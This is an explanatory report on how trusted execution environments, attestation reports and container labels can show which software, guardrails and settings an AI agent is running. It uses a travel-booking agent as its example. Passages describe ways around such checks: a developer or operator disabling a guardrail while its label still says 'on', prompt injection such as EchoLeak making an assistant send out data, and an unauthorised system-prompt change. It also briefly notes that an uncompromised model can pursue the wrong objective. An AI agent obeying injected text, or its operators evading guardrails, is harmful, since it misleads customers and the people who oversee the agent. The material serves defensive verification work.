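# Attestation of AI agent runtime integrity: what trusted execution environments and immutable container labels prove about the software running

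## What runs when an AI agent runs, and who vouches for it

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it plan, call tools, keep memory and act over many steps. The US standards agency uses nearly the same definition: NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". An agent that acts for people usually runs on a machine they cannot inspect, so they depend on statements about what runs there. Some of these come from people, such as a product page or a label that someone attached to the software. Others come from hardware. Certain processors compute a fingerprint of the software they load and sign it, and someone far away can compare that fingerprint with the one they expect. Engineers call this remote attestation.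 (In RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* the word also covers the paperwork with which companies document approved uses of a model, which is a different thing.)

For example, a customer might rent a travel-booking agent from a small company, give it a payment card and ask it to book flights and hotels. The company wrote the agent and is the developer. A cloud provider starts the agent, administers the machines and is the operator. The software is in a container, a packaged program with its own files. The customer cannot see the machine but can read the container's label, which says "guardrail version 3: on". A guardrail is a program that checks what an agent is about to do or say, using either fixed rules or a second model that predicts violations, and can block it. This one blocks any payment that is above the customer's limit or goes to a seller nobody has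 approved.

### The parts of a running agent

The model itself is a very large file of numbers called weights. A small company often does not hold that file, so its agent sends each request over the network to a model service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its hosting guide that the container needs a connection to Anthropic's servers and that an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads from its surroundings) can send the model calls to a different address. The guide recommends this to keep the access key outside the container, but whoever sets the variable could also use it to send the calls to a cheaper model.

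Some evidence suggests that customers do not always get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints sold by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with those of reference models. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprint check is statistical, so a failure suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and the figures do not carry over to official services. They do show how a developer could unknowingly misstate which model its own agent uses.

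An AI agent consists of a model and the program around it, which Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) call the harness in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. The harness controls how the agent splits up a task, what the model reads, which actions it can take and which of them need a person's approval. What the agent can do depends a good deal on the harness, so a customer can't judge the agent's abilities from the model's name alone. On one set of 169 programming tasks, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

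The harness also handles the system prompt, tool definitions and credentials. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before any request. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that assembles this prompt at start-up from a persona, memory, notes on each tool, behavioural rules and skills, mostly read from configuration files. Tool definitions list the actions available to the model and how to call them. Credentials are the passwords and keys that the agent uses to log in to other systems. According to *MalTool* (2026), they are commonly kept in a plain settings file, and any tool that the user installs inherits the agent's access to that file and to its memory.

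Where each part lives decides what a fingerprint of the software could cover.

| Part | In the container image | Set at launch | Changes while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not when a remote service supplies it | Its name and network address | The service can replace it |
| Program around the model | Yes | Switches for single features | Some coding agents edit their own |
| System prompt | The basic text | Extra configuration files | Memory notes can feed into it |
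| Tool definitions | Built-in tools | Addresses of outside tools | An outside tool can change after approval |
| Guardrail | Its code and rules | Often its on/off switch and limits | Any remote model it consults can change |
| Credentials | They should not be there | Yes | The operator may renew them |
| Memory and transcripts | No | The disk that holds them | Constantly |

*Hosting your agent* (Tang and Sharma, 2026) gives a worked example of a small research agent whose image holds the code, the system prompt and the tool list. The access key and the choice of model are supplied at launch, with Claude Sonnet as the default model, and the transcripts go to a separate disk. The server checks that callers hold a valid access token only if a launch setting is present, so the same image can run with or without that protection. If the booking company built its guardrail switch the same way, version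 3 could be in the image exactly as written but turned off.

For safety, Tang and Sharma's code limits the agent's tools to web search, but the running session's start-up message lists 24 tools, including a command shell and file writing. The limit probably works as a permission and does not stop the other tools from loading. A customer would want to know whether the agent can use them.

An agent can also change through use. Anthropic's guide warns that the agent's automatic memory loads into the system prompt even when the developer has told the program to ignore the other settings files, so a note the booking agent made on Monday can be part of its instructions on Tuesday. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classes the prompt, the tool grants and the credentials as mutable.

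### Hashes, signatures, images and tags

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one letter gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Someone who has a program's hash can therefore check whether a copy is exact, wherever it came from.

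A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from that holder and that nobody has altered it since, but this check doesn't show whether the message is true.

A container starts from an image, the packaged files and settings that the developer built. An image's digest is a hash that identifies that exact image. A tag, such as "booking-agent:v3", is a name that the publisher can move to another image. Tang and Sharma's logs show that they built their image twice under one name and got two hashes, one beginning b77b20 and the other feb4e0, although the log marks every build step as reused from earlier work. A customer who knew only the name could not tell which image was running. Comparing the hashes would reveal that the images differ, but not how.

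An image label is a key and value that the developer writes into the image when building it, so the image digest covers it. Someone can also attach labels to the container when creating it, or store them in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The image digest does not cover these later labels, and the platform's rules determine who may change them.

### Trusted execution environments and the roles in attestation

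A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes two properties of a TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read it. The TEE also keeps a measurement, a hash of the code and data loaded into it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP apply both to a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM.

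To attest, the TEE produces a signed report that includes the measurement and a fresh random number supplied by the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the measurement with the expected value, and checks for the random number to make sure nobody is replaying an old report. A report that passes is evidence that the machine was launched with the approved software. The measurement covers only the initial code and configuration, so it does not include the agent's memory notes from Monday.

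*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, an informational document that people often mistake for an internet standard. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects, and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result. With the booking agent, the attester is the confidential VM around the container, and the relying party is the customer deciding whether to hand over a card number. The verifier could be a program on the customer's laptop, or a service run by the chip maker or the booking company.

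RFC 9334 lets one party hold several roles. If the company that wrote the agent also runs the verifier, the customer still has to take the company's word. Evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from a verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the customer receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. In both models, the customer has to choose which verifier to believe. RFC 9334 calls this choice trust and distinguishes it from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system itself.

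Somebody also has to supply the reference value. If the customer copies it from the company's website, a match shows only that the company's program was loaded, not what the program does. The customer learns much more from a match if an outsider has read the source code and built the same image from it.

### Three adversaries

The value of a proof depends on which adversary the customer is worried about, because a guarantee against one may give no protection against another.

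The first candidate to vouch for an agent is the company that developed it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs a modified version. The paper's solution is to run a public guardrail inside a TEE, so that users can check the measurement. This relies on Amazon's cloud to measure the code correctly and protect the keys, and users must decide whether to trust the outside model services that the agent calls. The approach is reasonable if the worry is a small, unknown company, but it doesn't protect against Amazon.

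Most confidential computing products instead treat the cloud operator as a possible attacker and the code's author as trusted. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that an operator who controls the machine can read an agent's conversation history and silently alter what its tools return. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* contrasts confidential computing with ordinary Kubernetes use, where people accept this risk and trust the infrastructure provider. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes workloads in TEEs. In its *Trust Model Personas*, the data owner distrusts the operators but trusts the code that the workload's provider chose. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists the model provider as trusted to define the approved workload. A system of this kind will therefore protect the booking company's guardrail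 from tampering even if that guardrail approves every payment.

The developer and operator can also be the same firm, and someone inside it can alter the agent. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's account of such a case. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The account mentions no change to the model. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts, which lets people read the text that is supposed to be running, but they still need xAI's word or some other proof that this text is actually in use.

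An outsider has to get in first, and with an agent that can be as easy as getting it to read something. Prompt injection means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues recount, one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A hotel's web page could likewise contain a hidden instruction to the booking agent. The image and the launch settings would not change, so the measurement would not either. Edgeless Systems' *Contrast security overview* describes a product for confidential containers that treats the image's provider, the operator and the data's owner as mutually distrusting. That is stricter than the arrangements above, but the overview still acknowledges this limit by putting attacks on the application's own code out of scope.

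An agent can cause harm without an adversary. Besides hijacking and planted backdoors, NIST lists a separate risk that an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective.

### What the customer would ask

Some of the customer's questions are about code: which image is running (identified by digest, not tag), whether it contains guardrail version 3, and whether anyone outside the company has read that version.

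Other questions are about settings, such as whether the guardrail was on when the container started and with what spending limit, which model address the agent received, who wrote the label, and who could have edited it since. Correctly identifying the code doesn't answer any of these, as the access-token switch in Tang and Sharma's server shows.

The customer cares most about the remaining questions, which are about the agent's behaviour. Does every payment pass through the guardrail, or only those the model routes there? What does the agent do when a hotel page contains instructions for it? Has its memory changed its behaviour since it was tested? Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential identifying running software "authenticates the container and not the content". Such a credential does not guarantee what the process will do next.

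The evidence on these questions comes from hardware specifications, container platform documentation, formal analyses of attestation protocols, prototypes and their tests, published attacks, and audits and incidents in deployed services.

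## What an attestation report contains, according to the hardware specifications

On AMD hardware, an attestation report is a binary file of about one kilobyte that contains hashes, version numbers, flags and a signature. The processor computes some of the fields and copies the rest from the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) or from the operator's hypervisor. The signature covers both the computed and the copied fields, so a customer who receives a report on the booking agent's machine has to know where a field came from before relying on it.

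### From launch to verification

AMD SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as a possible attacker but still needs it to build the virtual machine. The hypervisor passes the initial memory, one page at a time, to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware. The secure processor hashes each page's contents, then hashes the result together with the page's address, type and access permissions and the digest of everything loaded so far to produce a new digest (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Loading the same code at a different address or loading the pages in a different order therefore changes the final digest. When the hypervisor finishes the launch, the secure processor stores the final digest as the launch measurement before the guest starts.

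A running guest can request a report at any time. It includes in the request a nonce, which is a fresh random number sent by the verifier. It normally adds the hash of a public key whose private half stays inside the virtual machine, so the customer can check that an encrypted connection ends in that machine. The hypervisor carries the request but cannot read or change it, because the guest and the secure processor share a key. The secure processor fills in the remaining fields, signs the report and sends it back.

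The verifier then works through these checks:

1. The certificates for the signing key must lead back to AMD's root key, and AMD must not have revoked them. Asad and colleagues advise building a copy of the root key into the verifier, since an attacker on the network could supply a false one.
2. The signature must match the report.
3. The firmware version must be at least the oldest one that the verifier accepts.
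4. The debug setting must be off.
5. The measurement must equal the reference value.
6. The report must contain the verifier's nonce and the hash of the key at the other end of the connection.

Checking only the signature would be a serious mistake, because genuine AMD hardware will sign a report for any program, including one that steals card numbers.

The measurement check fails only after the wrong program has been running for a while. To prevent this, the image's owner can sign an identity block, a short statement of the expected measurement and policy, which the hypervisor passes to the secure processor at launch. If the actual values differ, the guest doesn't start. Later reports include a hash of the owner's public key, so a verifier can accept any machine with that key hash instead of keeping a list of measurements. This is useful if the booking company ships a new version every week,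 but the customer must again trust the company about what each version contains.

### The fields on each platform

Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves follow much the same sequence with different terms. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that Amazon runs beside the customer's rented server, which is called the parent instance. AWS calls the enclave's measurements PCRs, short for platform configuration registers.

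| Purpose | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | MEASUREMENT | MRTD | PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 |
| Software that the guest records later | None in the processor's own report | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None among the six standard values |
| Values from outside the guest, fixed at launch | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | PCR3, PCR4 |
| Values from the guest, new in each report | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA | Nonce, public key, user data |
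| Debug setting | One bit of POLICY | One bit of ATTRIBUTES | Debug mode turns every PCR to zeros |
| Signer | The chip, with a key that AMD certifies | A quoting enclave, with a key that leads back to Intel | Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor |

### AMD SEV-SNP

The MEASUREMENT field holds the 384-bit launch measurement. For a typical Linux guest, it covers the boot firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small set of start-up files), the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover disks that the guest mounts later or code that it downloads. Container systems usually download the image after boot, so unless the builder has added a safeguard, the operator could replace the whole booking agent with another program and the measurement would still match.

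A builder can extend the measurement to an entire disk by including the disk's hash in the measured start-up options. The kernel then uses a feature called dm-verity to check each block against that hash as it reads the disk. Secret Network, which offers ready-made confidential VMs, measures both the root filesystem and the docker-compose file, which lists the containers to start. If that file names an image by tag, though, the image can change without changing the measurement.

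The measurement deliberately excludes some memory. One excluded page holds random keys that differ at every launch, so hashing them would make the result impossible to predict. Another holds the processor features that the hypervisor reports to the guest, and the firmware checks these values for plausibility instead of hashing them. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, this check helps the guest's owner only if the kernel uses the checked page at every stage of boot.

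AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the sources of the other fields. HOST_DATA is 256 bits that the hypervisor supplies at launch, and the firmware repeats them in every report on that guest. The firmware does not interpret these bits, so on its own the field is only an unverified claim by the operator, although some container systems put the hash of a settings document there and have measured code check it. REPORT_DATA is 512 bits from the guest, which the firmware also does not interpret. The hypervisor can also request a report on the guest, but the firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros, so a verifier that looks for its own nonce will reject the report.

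POLICY contains the rules for the guest, including the oldest acceptable firmware interface and whether debugging is allowed. Nobody can change it after launch. If debugging is allowed, the hypervisor can have the firmware decrypt the guest's memory, and the card number is no longer secret. The measurement does not cover the policy, so a verifier has to check both fields to distinguish a guest that allows debugging from an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

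The signature comes from the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The secure processor derives it with a one-way function from two inputs:

VCEK = f(secret in the chip, firmware version)

Every chip has its own secret, which AMD fuses into the silicon during manufacture, so every chip has its own keys. A chip can compute the key for its current firmware version and for older versions but not for newer ones. Suppose that AMD repairs a flaw in version 9. A processor still on version 8 cannot produce a version 9 signature, and a verifier that insists on version 9 will turn it away. (The real version number is a bundle that covers the boot loader, the secure processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode.)

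The hypervisor chooses which version's key signs the reports. It may keep using an older key after an update to give customers time to fetch the new certificates, but it can't choose a version newer than the installed one. The report can therefore understate the installed version but not overstate it, so a verifier that requires a minimum version won't accept an older one. This assumes that the secret stays in the chip, and Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted it from one generation of AMD processors.

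Because a VCEK identifies one physical chip, some cloud providers prefer the VLEK, a key AMD derives from a seed it keeps for each provider. The hypervisor can also disable the chip key. The firmware then still produces a report but fills the signature field with zeros, and a verifier must reject it.

AMD's January 2025 specification describes version 3 of the report. Version 5 adds fields that list which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now, so a verifier no longer has to infer this from the firmware version.

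### Intel TDX and the extend operation

Intel's base specification for its TDX module (Intel, 2025) describes a similar launch measurement called MRTD. The module is Intel software that sits between the hypervisor and a protected virtual machine. It records the address of each page as the hypervisor adds it, and a separate command hashes the page's contents in 256-byte pieces. The loader can skip this command for a page that the guest will wipe anyway, so MRTD covers the contents of only the pages that the loader measured. Once the hypervisor closes the measurement, it can add nothing more.

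MRCONFIGID resembles AMD's HOST_DATA. The hypervisor sets it when it creates the virtual machine, and Intel intends it to identify the configuration of the operating system or runtime. MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG identify the owner and the configuration of the workload. The module does not check that any of these three values is accurate. The guest supplies REPORTDATA, as on AMD, and this is where the nonce goes.

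TDX also has four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which have no counterpart in AMD's report. They start at zero, and the guest can add to them for as long as it runs. It cannot write a value of its own choosing into them. The only operation is to extend:

new register = SHA-384(old register followed by new digest)

SHA-384 is related to SHA-256 but produces a longer, 48-byte digest. A toy hash with two-digit registers and digests shows how extending works. Each step writes the new digest after the old register value to make a four-digit number, divides that number by 97, and stores the remainder in the register. In this example, the register starts at 00, and the guest records a start-up program with digest 12, then the booking agent's image with digest 34, then a settings file with digest 56. The first step turns 0012 into 12, the second turns 1234 into 70, and the third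 turns 7056 into 72.

| What the guest records | Register after each step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 34, 56 | 12, 70, 72 | 72 |
| The first two in the other order: 34, 12, 56 | 34, 17, 10 | 10 |
| An altered agent image: 12, 35, 56 | 12, 71, 75 | 75 |
| No agent image: 12, 56 | 12, 92 | 92 |

Each final value depends on every entry and on their order. With the toy hash, an attacker could easily find an extra entry that brings 75 back to 72, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-384. A verifier needs the list of entries to interpret the register's value, and can check the list by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the value in the signed report.

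An attacker who takes over the guest can't remove what it has already recorded. However, the guest's own software determines what is recorded. If the start-up program never enters the agent's image in a register, the report will still be valid but contain nothing about the agent. If a program records its settings and then changes them, the register stays the same. Because the register's completeness depends on the software that fills it, that software should itself be part of MRTD or of an earlier entry. Since version 6.16, Linux has presented the registers as files. Reading a file returns the register's current value, and writing to it extends the register, according to the Linux kernel (2025) documentation.

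A TDX report gets its signature in two stages. The processor first protects the report with a secret key that only it can use, so only software on the same machine can check the report. A quoting enclave, a small protected program on that machine, checks the report and signs its contents with the enclave's own key, producing the quote that a remote verifier receives. Another Intel enclave certifies the quoting key, and Intel certifies that enclave's key. On some newer platforms, a protected virtual machine does the quoting and a security engine in the hardware certifies it, but the certificate chain still ends at Intel.

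The first stage can fail for harmless reasons. If the operator updates the processor's microcode after a report is made but before it is checked, the secret key changes and the check fails. Intel recommends requesting a new report and trying again three to five times.

### AWS Nitro Enclaves

In AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the enclave's image file, PCR1 the kernel and start-up code, and PCR2 the application. Amazon's tool builds the image file from an ordinary container image, so the application is measured without extra work by the developer. In this respect, a Nitro Enclave would give the booking company more by default than a confidential VM that downloads its container after boot. The tool prints the three values after the build, and the company can publish them immediately.

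PCR3 and PCR4 tie the enclave to its parent instance. PCR3 covers the instance's access role (a named set of permissions in Amazon's cloud), and PCR4 covers the instance's identifier. In AWS's instructions, each value comes from a single extend step, which appends the text of the role or identifier to 48 zero bytes and takes the SHA-384 hash of the result. PCR8 covers the certificate of whoever signed the image file. In AWS's example, signing the file adds PCR8 without changing PCR0, PCR1 or PCR2, so a verifier can require a specific program, a specific signer, or both.

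An enclave that starts in debug mode gets a document whose PCRs are all zeros. A verifier that compares only the measurement will still reject this document, so the zeros are harder to overlook than a single bit in AMD's policy field.

The Nitro Hypervisor produces and signs the document, so Amazon both operates the machine and vouches for it. On AMD or Intel hardware, by contrast, the cloud provider needs a signature under a key that the chip maker has certified. The guardrail proof of Jin and colleagues relies on Amazon's signature, so it offers no protection against Amazon.

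A document signed by Amazon can also fail to reflect changes to parts of the system. Amazon offers a related document for whole rented servers, in which PCR0 and PCR1 are constant, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. On other machines, those registers change with the earliest boot code. Amazon controls that code on its servers and keeps the values constant so that it can update the code without breaking customers' checks. Customers therefore cannot tell from those two registers when the code has been updated.

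### Adding a GPU

The booking company sends its model requests to a remote service, but a company that runs its own model usually runs it on a graphics processor (GPU). The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with their own signed measurements. A GPU is still not a complete TEE on its own, as Intel (2026) explains in the documentation for its Trust Authority verification service. It needs a confidential VM, which exchanges keys with the GPU and sends it data over an encrypted channel. NVIDIA's release notes describe a bounce buffer, a staging area for encrypted data passing between the two.

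In Intel's combined procedure, a program in the confidential VM collects the TDX quote and gets the GPU's signed measurements and certificates from the NVIDIA driver. It sends all of this to Intel's service, which checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA's service checks the signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with signed lists of expected values, called reference manifests. Intel then includes NVIDIA's result in its own signed result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

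Intel's sample result for a Blackwell GPU gives the driver version as 590.48.01 and shows that debugging is off, secure boot is on, and the nonce matched. It also has a field for the measurement comparison, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines as "success" when the run-time measurements match the manifest. The manifests cover the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. No field identifies the language model on the GPU or the program using it. A customer who wants evidence about the model has to get it from the confidential VM, for instance from a register where measured software recorded the hash of the weights before loading them.

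A shared nonce shows that the CPU and GPU reports are both fresh, but it doesn't prove that this GPU serves this virtual machine. The VM's software establishes that link when it sets up the encrypted channel between them, so a verifier should know what that software is. Secret Network makes the link more explicit by having its VMs put the GPU report's nonce in AMD's REPORT_DATA field, next to the fingerprint of the certificate used for encrypted connections. The processor's signature then covers a reference to one particular GPU report.

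The arrangement makes the customer depend on NVIDIA as well. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result, and the nonce may expire in the meantime. Intel also offers to check the GPU's evidence with a local program, but this still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate information. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool that runs the check on the confidential VM itself. This suits an administrator logged in to the VM, but a remote customer would have to rely on the VM's software to run the tool and report the result correctly.

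### Reference values and reproducible builds

A measurement on AMD or Intel hardware is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. It is useful when someone can match it to known software, usually by computing in advance what the hardware should report. For AMD, the program sev-snp-measure computes this value from the boot firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, kernel command line and number of virtual processors. If the booking company moves its agent to a machine with more virtual processors, it will need a new reference value even though the code hasn't changed.

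To check the company's published value, an outsider would build every component from the source code and feed the results to the same program. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same bytes. The bytes will differ if a file contains a timestamp, if the compiler's output varies, or if the developer has not fixed a dependency to one version and the outsider gets a newer copy. Tang and Sharma's research agent, which got two different hashes from two builds under one name, would probably fail this check. The outsider could not tell from the mismatch whether the cause was a harmless timestamp or a backdoor.

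Matching values help only if the measurement or a register covers the agent's image. If the kernel were reproducible but the agent running on it were unmeasured, the values would match, but the customer would learn nothing about the guardrail.

Without a reference value, a report shows that some program runs on genuine hardware with a certain firmware version. A customer could record today's measurement and notice if it changes later, which has some use, but an unchanged measurement doesn't show that the program was safe to begin with. Forough and colleagues similarly write that evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it.

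Most customers never build a kernel, so they get the reference value from someone else. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes a command-line tool for customers that comes with reference values for the service that verifies all the other containers. The documentation therefore treats the tool as the root of trust and calls checking its authenticity essential. An attacker who can replace the tool can substitute false reference values without attacking the hardware.

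The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it leads to something real, such as an audit. The group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, suggests that a vendor pay for one audit on which all its customers can rely, or publish the programs in an open repository. A transparency log, a public list that the vendor can add to but can't quietly delete from, would support the repository. Such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked at the software, but it makes it hard for an operator to run a malicious version for one customer and later deny it. This seems the more realistic route for closed-source parts such as GPU firmware, which the customer can't rebuild and for which NVIDIA supplies both the product and the reference values.

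### Which parts of an agent the report covers

A TEE can protect parts of an agent that it doesn't measure. In the single-agent design that Forough and colleagues sketch, the protected boundary encloses the agent's program, local memory and credentials, but not outside tools and storage. The operator can't read the booking agent's notes inside that boundary, but the measurement doesn't include them.

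The defaults below apply to a confidential VM that starts Linux and then downloads the agent's container. A Nitro Enclave also measures the container image's contents by default.

| Agent part | Measured by default | Measured if the builder arranges it | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware, kernel, start-up options | Yes | | Later changes in memory |
| Program around the model | No | Yes, through a disk hash or a run-time register | Changes that the program makes to itself afterwards |
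| System prompt and built-in tool definitions | No | The text in the image | Text that the agent adds from memory |
| Guardrail code and rules | No | Yes, with the image | Whether every payment passes through it |
| Guardrail switch, spending limit, model address | No, unless they are on the kernel's command line | Yes, through a host-supplied field or a run-time register | Changes after the guest has recorded them |
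| Model weights on the same machine | No | Yes, if measured software hashes the file before loading it | What the model will answer |
| Model at a remote service | No | Only its name and address | The model itself, unless the service offers its own report |
| GPU driver and firmware | No | Yes, through a separate GPU report | Which model or program uses the GPU |
| Outside tools and web pages | No | Only their addresses | Their behaviour and content |
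| Credentials | No | Rarely useful, since the operator may renew them | How the agent uses them |
| Memory and transcripts | No | A starting copy | Everything that the agent writes later |

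## What the documentation says about labels and annotations, and who can change them

The booking agent's customer would find a label such as "guardrail version 3: on" much easier to read than an attestation report. Container platforms offer several places to put such a label, and their documentation describes some of them as immutable or static. But the platforms use the words "label" and "annotation" for four kinds of metadata with different rules, so how much this helps the customer depends on where the label is.

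Docker is a widely used program for building images and starting containers. Kubernetes starts containers on machines, called nodes, in units called pods, which usually hold one container each. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) is an industry body that maintains the common image format.

| Metadata | Location | Author | Who can change it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image label | The image's configuration file | Whoever builds the image | Nobody, without creating an image with a different digest |
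| Container label | Docker's settings for one container | The image's builder, unless the person starting the container overrides it | Nobody while the container exists, but the operator can replace the container |
| OCI image annotation | The image's manifest, or an index that lists several manifests | Whoever builds or publishes the image | Nobody, without changing the hash of the file that holds it |
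| Pod label or annotation | The Kubernetes record of the pod | Whoever creates the pod | Anyone with permission to update pods, at any time |

### Labels and annotations inside an image

An image is a set of files that refer to one another by hash. The program's own files are in archives called layers. A small text file, the configuration, lists the hashes of the layers along with the default start-up command, the environment variables and the labels, as the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Configuration* sets out. Another text file, the manifest, lists the hashes of the configuration and the layers. The image digest is the hash of the manifest, according to CNCF's *Image Digest*, a draft glossary entry from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. In simplified form:

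image ID = SHA-256(settings, labels, layer hashes)

image digest = SHA-256(image ID, layer hashes, manifest annotations)

If the booking company changes one label from "on" to "off", the image ID changes. The manifest contains the image ID, so the image digest changes too. A customer who kept the old digest can detect the edit without knowing anything about labels. This is why the OCI specification calls the configuration immutable. Anyone can edit a copy of the file, but the result is a new image.

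The configuration can include the build time, which is one of the harmless differences that give a rebuilt image a new digest. People can easily confuse the image ID with the image digest. They are hashes of different files, so a mismatch between them is not evidence that the image has changed.

Image annotations are similar to labels but sit outside the configuration. Docker's *Annotations* explains that a builder's annotations go into the manifest by default, where the image digest covers them. A builder can also put them in an index, a file that points to a separate manifest for each type of processor. In Docker's example, the index entry for a manifest whose digest begins d20246 has an annotation that links to the documentation. Since this annotation is outside the manifest, someone else could publish another index that lists the same manifest with a different annotation, without changing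 the manifest's digest.

Image annotations may never reach the running container. The Open Container Initiative's *Conversion to OCI Runtime Configuration* requires a program that prepares a container to copy the image's labels into the container's settings, where they are called "annotations". The program should not copy annotations from the manifest or the index. If a label and an annotation have the same key but different values, the label's value takes precedence. Someone who inspected the booking agent's container would probably see the company's labels but not its image annotations.

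Docker also uses the word "attestation" for a record of how an image was built and what it contains. The builder attaches this record to the image index as a separate manifest. The record is unrelated to a processor's signed report.

### Container labels

A new container starts with its image's labels. The person who starts it can add labels or override the existing ones with a command-line option. From then on, Docker calls the labels static for the lifetime of the container, and changing one requires recreating the container. (Docker's own cluster system, Swarm, is an exception, since administrators can update the labels on its nodes and services at any time.)

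A "static" label therefore can't be edited later, but it can be false from the start. If the image's label was "guardrail version 3: off", the operator could start the container with "guardrail version 3: on". Inspecting the image would show "off", and inspecting the container would show "on". The OCI's conversion document explicitly allows this kind of override. It treats whatever the caller supplies as a change to the image's configuration and places no restrictions on such changes. The operator could also remove the container and start another with the same name and different labels.

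The image's environment variables and start-up command are also defaults, so an operator could turn off the guardrail at launch without changing the label. This is probably a bigger problem for the customer than a false label, because comparing the container's label with the image's would not reveal it.

A label's key doesn't show who wrote the label. Docker recommends that tool developers begin their keys with a domain they own, written in reverse, and asks people not to use someone else's domain without permission. It doesn't enforce these guidelines, so a label that starts with a company's domain could come from anyone.

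### Pod labels and annotations

Kubernetes keeps a record of every pod, which people and programs read and change through a central program, the API server. Users can add and modify labels "at any time", according to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*. In its example, one command finds every pod with the label app=nginx and adds the label tier=fe. The three pods listed afterwards had been running for 23 minutes, so the labels changed without a restart. Users can also add and modify Kubernetes annotations at any time, according to AWS's *annotations*.

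Kubernetes uses labels to select pods. For example, a service, which directs network traffic, sends requests to pods that have the labels it specifies. Some systems also issue identities to programs based on their labels. Annotations hold other information. Kubernetes' *Annotations* suggests uses ranging from the phone number of the person responsible to instructions that change how a tool behaves. Confidential containers, for instance, can receive their initdata, a settings document, through an annotation.

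A pod label's value can have at most 63 characters, and only letters, digits, dashes, underscores and dots. The booking company would have to change "guardrail version 3: on" to something like "v3-on". An image digest has 64 hexadecimal digits, one too many for a label. It fits in an annotation, which can contain any text, but anyone with permission to update the pod can rewrite it there.

The program in the pod can change as well. Kubernetes' *Pods* says that most of a pod's metadata is immutable, including its name, unique identifier and creation time. The container's image is one of the few fields in the pod's specification that someone can update in place. Huawei Cloud's *Updating a Specified Pod* lists labels, annotations and images among the few fields that its interface can update. The booking agent's pod could therefore keep its name, identifier and "v3-on" label while its container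 switched to another program.

Environment variables are on neither list. If the guardrail switch is a plain environment variable in the pod's specification, nobody can turn it off in place, although someone can replace the image that contains the guardrail. Kubernetes counts changes to the specification in its generation field, so a careful observer could notice a new image. Labels are outside the specification, so editing them doesn't raise the count.

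Most pods come from a template, for example in a Deployment, which keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. When someone changes the template, Kubernetes creates new pods instead of editing the old ones, so a customer who recorded a pod's identifier would see a different one after an ordinary update. But updating pods through a template is a convention, and a dishonest operator doesn't have to follow it.

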